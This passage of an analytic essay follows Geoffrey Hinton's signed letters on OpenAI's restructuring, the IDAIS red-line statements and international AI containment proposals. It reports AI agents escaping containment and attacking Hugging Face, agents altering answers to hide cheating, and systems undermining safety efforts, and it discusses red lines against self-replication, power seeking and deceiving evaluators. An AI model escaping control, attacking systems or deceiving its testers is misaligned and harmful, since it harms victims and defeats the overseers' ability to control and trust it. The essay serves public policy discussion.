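3. Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns whatever exceeds it.
4. Independent directors form a majority of the board.
5. AGI, once it exists, belongs to the nonprofit. Microsoft, a major investor, had no right to it.
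6. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and assist it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described most of these to Congress in May 2023 as reasons to trust the company. The legal duty is probably the most important, because without it the others depend on goodwill. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and most of them would want more profit.

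The signatories also argued that no sale price could make up for the loss of control, because the nonprofit could not use the money to buy comparable influence over AGI. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. They added that OpenAI had not put a price on control, and that the nonprofit would swap its existing financial interest for shares and might get nothing for the control it gave up.

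The Manhattan Project comparison is a bit too strong. The United States had one such project in 1943, but OpenAI had several close rivals, so controlling it gave the nonprofit less say over how AGI turns out. The point about price doesn't depend on the comparison, though. OpenAI was proposing to spend the money on health care, education and science, not on making AGI safe.

On competition, the signatories replied that OpenAI's lead would help humanity only if the company handled AGI better than its rivals would, which they doubted. They cited reports that it had rushed safety tests, broken a promise to give its safety team 20% of its computing power, pressed departing staff into agreeing not to criticise it, and lobbied privately against regulation while supporting it in public, though it had openly opposed SB 1047. They answered the argument that America must reach AGI before China by saying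 that a nonprofit with that aim could give its resources to another American lab. Hinton's worry about China had kept him from signing the pause letter, but it was no obstacle here because this letter did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

The list of failings also weakens the signatories' case, because everything on it happened while the nonprofit was in control. The board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. The signatories partly accepted the problem, writing that the safeguards had apparently not been enough to stop managers from trying to remove them. A rarely enforced duty is still better than none, but the record suggests that legal control is of little use to a board without the staff, information and independence to exercise it.

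The letter asked the attorneys general to demand answers to 13 questions, such as what had changed since Altman praised the safeguards to Congress, and who could take action if the new company did something clearly harmful to humanity. It also asked them to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in control, with a stronger board that had its own staff and budget. Hinton's letter supporting SB 813 carries the same date, so on paper he endorsed both a voluntary scheme for the industry and a strict legal duty for OpenAI that day. The difference makes some sense, because OpenAI had taken on its duty by choosing to be a charity.

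### From the first plan to the final one

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The subsidiary would still become a PBC and drop its profit caps. OpenAI said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

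A week later five people, not including Hinton, sent the attorneys general a follow-up letter. Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that the nonprofit's "control" might mean little. If the PBC's directors had to decide whether to delay a profitable model for more safety tests, they would by default have to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, no matter who appointed them. If they released the model, the nonprofit could at most replace them, and the new directors would face the same decision under the same duty. The five therefore wanted the PBC's founding document to put the mission first, and the nonprofit or another independent body to have the power to enforce it.

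Hinton did sign the next open letter, published on 4 August 2025. Encode (2025), whose staff helped organise it, named him first among more than 100 signatories. The signatories asked OpenAI seven questions, including whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its mission first, whether board members had financial conflicts of interest, what would happen to the profit caps, and whether OpenAI would commercialise AGI. They asked only for information, so Hinton committed himself to less by signing this letter than by signing the April one.

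OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. The table compares the six safeguards with the original plan and the result. It draws on comparisons that Not For Private Gain made in April and in its November *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| Safeguard | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
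|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Duty that attorneys general can enforce | No | Partly: they oversee the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 concessions |
| Profit caps | Reportedly no | No |
| Majority of independent directors | No commitment | Yes, but the PBC's board judges who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No | No |
| Stop competing and assist | No commitment | Yes, through the Charter, but not in the PBC's founding document |

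The most valuable concession is that the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The nonprofit also appoints the PBC's directors and can dismiss them. Other shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

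OpenAI's nonprofit used to own about 2% of the business, according to a press report, and was entitled to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. It came out of the restructuring with 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If OpenAI is merely very successful, the nonprofit will probably be richer than under the old rules. If AGI produces the nearly infinite wealth that OpenAI's leaders have talked about, the nonprofit will probably be much poorer than under those rules, because investors will keep the profits above the old caps. Not For Private Gain noted that the warrant also gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed.

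OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and keeps the mission at its centre. The four signatories of the November statement called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", but also a substantial improvement on the first plan. Hinton did not sign the statement, so he may not share this view. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Although the removal looks bad, the purpose that the April letter quoted from the Articles didn't contain the word either, and the new duty to put the mission first in safety decisions has more legal force than that word in a mission statement.

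The signatories of the April letter argued that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its finances required the nonprofit to give up control, and later events support them. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, after it had removed its profit caps but while the nonprofit could still halt a release. Investors might have paid even more for a company without a nonprofit above it, but the nonprofit's remaining control did not stop them from investing.

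### Who changed OpenAI's mind?

OpenAI changed course less than three weeks after the April letter, but the change is hard to credit to the letter because too many others were pushing in the same direction. The California Attorney General's Office (2025), in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, described extensive negotiations with the company and an investigation of a year and a half, which therefore began about a year before the letter. Musk's lawsuit put the same charitable promises before a court, and former employees tried to file a brief in support of it that April. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations, also wrote to Bonta.

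OpenAI may also have had its own reasons. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly as a possible defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. So OpenAI was discussing some form of nonprofit control two months before Hinton signed anything addressed to the attorneys general.

The best evidence for the campaign's influence is that some of the final terms resemble what it asked for. The follow-up letter in May called for the PBC's founding document to put the mission first, and the document does so for safety decisions. The letter also called for the nonprofit to have the power to dismiss directors, which it now has. But experienced charity lawyers in the two attorneys general's offices could easily have thought of both terms themselves. Hinton's influence is even harder to isolate, since he was one of 37 signatories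 in April and didn't sign the more technical letter that the outcome most resembles. His name probably helped the campaign get attention, a modest contribution that matters when officials are deciding how hard to press a powerful company.

### The first year

In September 2026, five people from two advocacy groups, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, published a review of how well OpenAI had kept its commitments under the deal. Hinton was not one of them. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated 20 commitments and found that OpenAI was complying with five and presumably with another eight, in most cases because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken and the other four as partly met, uncertain or too early to judge.

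The best news came from the trial in Musk's lawsuit, where Zico Kolter, a nonprofit board member who chairs its safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not resisted. The committee therefore has real power. But OpenAI has not explained which models it delayed, when or why, and the committee is older than the restructuring, so one or both of the requested delays may have happened under the previous structure.

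The reviewers doubted that the committee had enough support. Its members are part-time directors, and the reviewers found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and by September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. The committee may have undisclosed support, but Taylor's description fits poorly with an arrangement whose main appeal was that the nonprofit would oversee safety.

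In a serious containment failure in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of the environment meant to confine them and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The nonprofit had kept its authority over safety matters like this one. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had known about earlier warning signs, though OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that its "inability to control" its products might pose an imminent risk of substantial harm, and told it to preserve documents. The California attorney general's office has since opened an investigation, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*. The August letter relies mainly on consumer protection and data privacy laws,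 which apply to any company, so states could have acted in this case even if OpenAI had completely abandoned nonprofit control. The charitable duty adds a way to question the nonprofit's directors about their oversight.

The reviewers also complained that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, as it had to do within a year of the restructuring. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, filled that role on 9 September, joining the board and its safety committee. Two of the 11 directors now sit only on the nonprofit's board, which the *OpenAI Report Card* considers the bare minimum. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable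 level.

OpenAI must also publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. It had not published one by the time of the September review, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has since. The reviewers wanted the report to cover what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, what staff it has, and how OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing and assist. They also asked whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief has told employees to expect in 2027 or sooner.

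## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and other calls for international rules

Hinton has signed several documents that call for international rules on AI. Three come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which scientists from China and the West write joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI.

### Who meets, and why

Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings with local partners and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the project's own account.

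The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include people who aren't computer scientists, such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, signed in Beijing. Almost no one from Western labs signed. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic did so in Venice and Shanghai, but the lists name no employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, whose models the statements would restrict.

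American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. Fortune (2024) reported that the scientists praised that meeting but wanted more cooperation. A separate channel lets scientists discuss how a model might deceive its testers without committing their governments to anything. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, co-hosted the Venice dialogue. The first big nuclear treaty partly credited to Pugwash, the partial test ban, came six years after the first conference, and many of the IDAIS scientists don't think they have that long.

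Signing a statement and attending the meeting are different things, and for Hinton they often came apart.

| Dialogue | Subject of the statement | Did Hinton sign? | Did he attend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Safety research and governance | No | No sign that he did |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Yes | Unclear |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, safety assurance, verification | Yes | Remotely |
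| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and human control | Yes | Yes |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | No sign that he did | No sign that he did |

The organisers name Hinton among the scientists who worked on the Beijing statement but do not say whether he travelled there. Tobin reported in the New York Times that Hinton joined the Venice signatories remotely. Shanghai is the only one of the three meetings that the organisers clearly say he attended in person.

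### Beijing: five red lines

A red line is an AI behaviour or use that an agreement would forbid outright. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the result of the Beijing meeting, proposes five and describes the list as incomplete:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system should be unable to copy or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to it and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
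- **Power seeking.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

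Some of these red lines are much easier to test than others. Researchers can put a model in a sealed environment and see whether it can copy itself. But someone has to decide how much influence is "undue", and a system that crosses the deception line would by definition be good at passing tests. This is a strong reason to make developers prove that a system is safe. The *Science* paper, which shares several authors with the Beijing statement, proposed this requirement two months later.

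The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day. The executives included Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the nonprofit FAR.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", which did not commit them to anything.

Two years later, AI systems were already coming close to some of the lines. On 23 September 2026, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. The attack on Hugging Face may well have crossed the line on cyberattacks, depending on what counts as serious harm. Hiding cheating on a task is a milder kind of deception than the one the Beijing statement would forbid, but the difference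 is not very reassuring. No agreement existed that would have allowed anyone to enforce either line.

### Venice: who checks, and who answers the phone

The Venice statement covers enforcement in more detail. It calls AI safety a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from safety work wherever it is done, and makes three proposals.

One proposal is for emergency preparedness agreements and institutions. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who signed all four statements from Oxford to Shanghai, explained the need to Tobin by asking "who are you going to call?" if a catastrophe happened in six months or researchers found models starting to improve themselves. Under the proposal, countries' AI safety authorities would join an international body and work with experts to set up incident reporting and contingency plans. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public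 Good* suggests that the body could later set standards and help enforce them, for example by making market access depend on compliance.

Another is a Safety Assurance Framework, under which the developer of a frontier model would have to show its own country's authorities that the model won't cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Models below certain early-warning thresholds would need only limited testing, while those above them would need much stronger evidence. Futurism's *Loss of human control or malicious use of these AI systems* criticised the Venice statement as vague about what the risks are. That's fair if one reads the statement alone, but it refers to the Beijing list, which is fairly specific.

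The last proposal is for independent research on safety and verification, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. Verification here means methods that let one country check another's claims about its AI without learning its secrets. The signatories mention independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and security features on AI chips. A chip might confirm that a training run stayed below a declared size without revealing the model.

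These proposals address two common objections to international rules, that rivals won't comply and that nobody can tell if they cheat. Hinton had raised both objections himself in 2023.

Market access is a decent answer to the first objection where companies want to sell abroad, because they would lose foreign customers if their country refused to check its labs. It does much less to restrain a military programme or a lab that keeps its best model for internal research. Hinton and his co-authors worry about that kind of lab in their 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion.

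The answer to the second objection is more of a research plan than a solution. The statement calls for work on verification because reliable methods didn't yet exist. Hinton's old doubt therefore still applied when he signed, though research could remove it. An agreement could start with large training runs, which need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity and so are easier for inspectors to detect than a stolen model running on rented computers.

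### Shanghai: the interest that rivals share

The Shanghai dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners. Its statement is about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and about keeping those systems under human control. The 32 signatories, with Hinton listed first, wrote that some current systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They treated deception as something researchers had observed, whereas the Beijing signatories had wanted to forbid it in advance.

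They asked for three things:

- Governments should require safety assurance from developers, with rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring both before and after release.
- Countries should agree on global red lines that others can verify, and an international body should coordinate standards and checks.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers don't have to add safety afterwards.

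As in Beijing, the scientists then took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

The day after the dialogue ended, Hinton gave a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, also in Shanghai. He compared people developing AI to someone with a pet tiger cub, who had better make sure it never wants to kill them when it grows up. He argued that getting rid of AI isn't an option because it is too useful and some countries would keep it anyway.

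His main argument was that rivals such as China and the United States might cooperate to prevent AI from taking control from people, because no government wants that to happen. A country that found a way to prevent it, he argued, would be glad to tell the others. He didn't expect countries to work together on defending against cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos, because they use these against each other. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear war at the height of the Cold War, a precedent that the Beijing statement also cites. He proposed a network of national institutes that would study how to train AI so that it doesn't want to take over. He thought the techniques for making AI benevolent might be largely separate from those for making it intelligent, in which case countries could share the first without revealing the second.

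This shared interest is the best reply to Hinton's own 2023 argument that China would carry on if America stopped, though it works better for sharing research than for restraint. If America gives China a technique for keeping AI under control, both are safer even if China gives nothing back. But if America slows its labs and China doesn't, America may fall behind and be no safer. A government can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still believe that its own lab will keep control, and that losing the race is the more urgent danger. Hinton's network of institutes is therefore quite plausible, while the red lines would still need verification.

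It is uncertain whether safety techniques can be separated from those that make a model more capable. Safety work often makes a model more useful too, and a government might hesitate to share such work with a rival.

### London: a narrower common enemy

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang met again for the fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names those four but not Hinton, so there is no good reason to count the declaration among those he signed.

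The London statement is still relevant to his argument because it concerns a shared interest in one of the areas where he expected none. States attack each other's computers, but they would all prefer that terrorists and criminals couldn't do so. The London signatories warned that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain certain state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger tests before release and, where necessary, delays. They wanted these in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

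The London proposals are also more practical than the earlier ones. They include early access to strong models for people who defend computer systems, identity checks for users of the most dangerous capabilities, and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Governments could begin most of these without settling whether AI might escape human control, though the signatories also describe the hacking threat as a warning of that risk.

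### A deadline at the end of 2026

The most obvious objection to the IDAIS statements is that they are not binding. Zhang told FAR.AI, in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, that many governments, including China's, had nevertheless used them as a reference when writing policies and regulations. He is in a position to know, but he also helped found the dialogues, and he named no particular law. The statements have probably influenced policy, but that influence is hard to trace.

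The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, appealed more directly to governments, urging them to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, lists Hinton among more than 200 signatories, along with Bengio, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa and Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI. Governments would choose the red lines, which could include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance.

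Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had both signed the 2023 extinction statement, did not endorse this one. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* suggests the reason was the statement's demand for binding rules, since most large AI companies prefer commitments they can adjust themselves. At the launch, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, said that companies' own policies fall short of real enforcement and that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth".

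According to The Verge Today, Russell said that a company that can't show its system would stay within the lines can comply by not building AGI until it knows how to make it safe. He compared this to nuclear power, whose developers had to have some idea of how to stop a plant from exploding before building one. This is a good answer to the complaint that compliance is technically impossible, but it does nothing to make a reluctant rival comply.

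As the deadline approaches, there is no sign of the agreement that the signatories wanted. Governments have taken smaller steps:

- **The United States and China** began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, around Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, recount. The two countries had already agreed, before the Global Call, that people and not AI should control nuclear weapons.
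- **The White House** obtained a safety accord that month from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).
- **Britain's AI Security Institute** can again get early access to American models for safety tests, because the Trump administration lifted its block on 11 October.
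- **The European Union** bans some uses of AI under its AI Act. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

The talks between Washington and Beijing matter most, since no red line can be global without both countries. The two governments had already met in Geneva in 2024, but more than two years later they were still only beginning a dialogue. The Global Call's deadline was probably never realistic, but having one makes it easy to check whether governments have met it.

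### The containment letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 Hinton joined a much more specific appeal, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). It has 420 signatories, from 34 countries by Reuters' count. Reuters and an article in the Canadian technology publication BetaKit, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), both name Hinton among them.

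Hinton appears to have been only a signatory of the letter. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that "we drafted this letter" after talking to people in AI and computer security. They were worried about AI models that had broken out of containment during tests, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. The letter warns that future incidents will do far more damage to critical infrastructure unless developers change their practices.

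The letter makes three recommendations. Organisations that build or test AI models capable of hacking should immediately adopt much stronger containment, at first by disconnecting the models from the internet, or "airgapping" them. Since an airgapped model can't do much useful work online, an international body should then develop standard practices for safely giving models more access. Developers would have to report every security incident involving a containment failure to this body, which would keep a record. The reports would eventually become public so that others can learn from them and hold developers to account.

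The proposed body would standardise best practices and record failures. The signatories give it no power to inspect a lab, fine a company or stop a release, though headlines described it as a regulator that would enforce safety standards. The signatories write that developers "must" report incidents but do not say who would enforce this, and they set no deadline for reporting or publication. A company whose AI has just broken into someone else's computers has obvious reasons to delay. California's SB 53, by comparison, usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident.

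This modest approach has advantages. A government can join a register of accidents without agreeing to slow its labs. Compliance is also easier to check than with a ban on power seeking, because a reported break-in usually has a victim who can confirm it. However, publishing a detailed account of how a model escaped could help a person or another model repeat the escape, which may be why the letter uses the word "eventually".

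Yann LeCun did not sign. Reuters reports his view that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not an existential risk. That view is compatible with the letter, which allows that the incidents may show a lapse in ordinary security practice, that AI isn't reliably aligned, or both, and recommends work on both problems. If LeCun is right, better containment and public accident reports are the obvious remedy. Virkkunen's confidence in the AI Act is a more relevant objection, but a European law can't make American and Chinese authorities share what they know about escapes in their own labs.

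In late September, two weeks before the scientists made their proposal, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested something similar, an international "technology stability board". It would include ways to report incidents, but would also regulate testing, model evaluation and the release of models. The board would have much more power than the scientists asked for, which would bring it closer to the institution "with teeth" that Iliadis wanted. That power would also make it harder for the American and Chinese governments to accept than a shared list of accidents.
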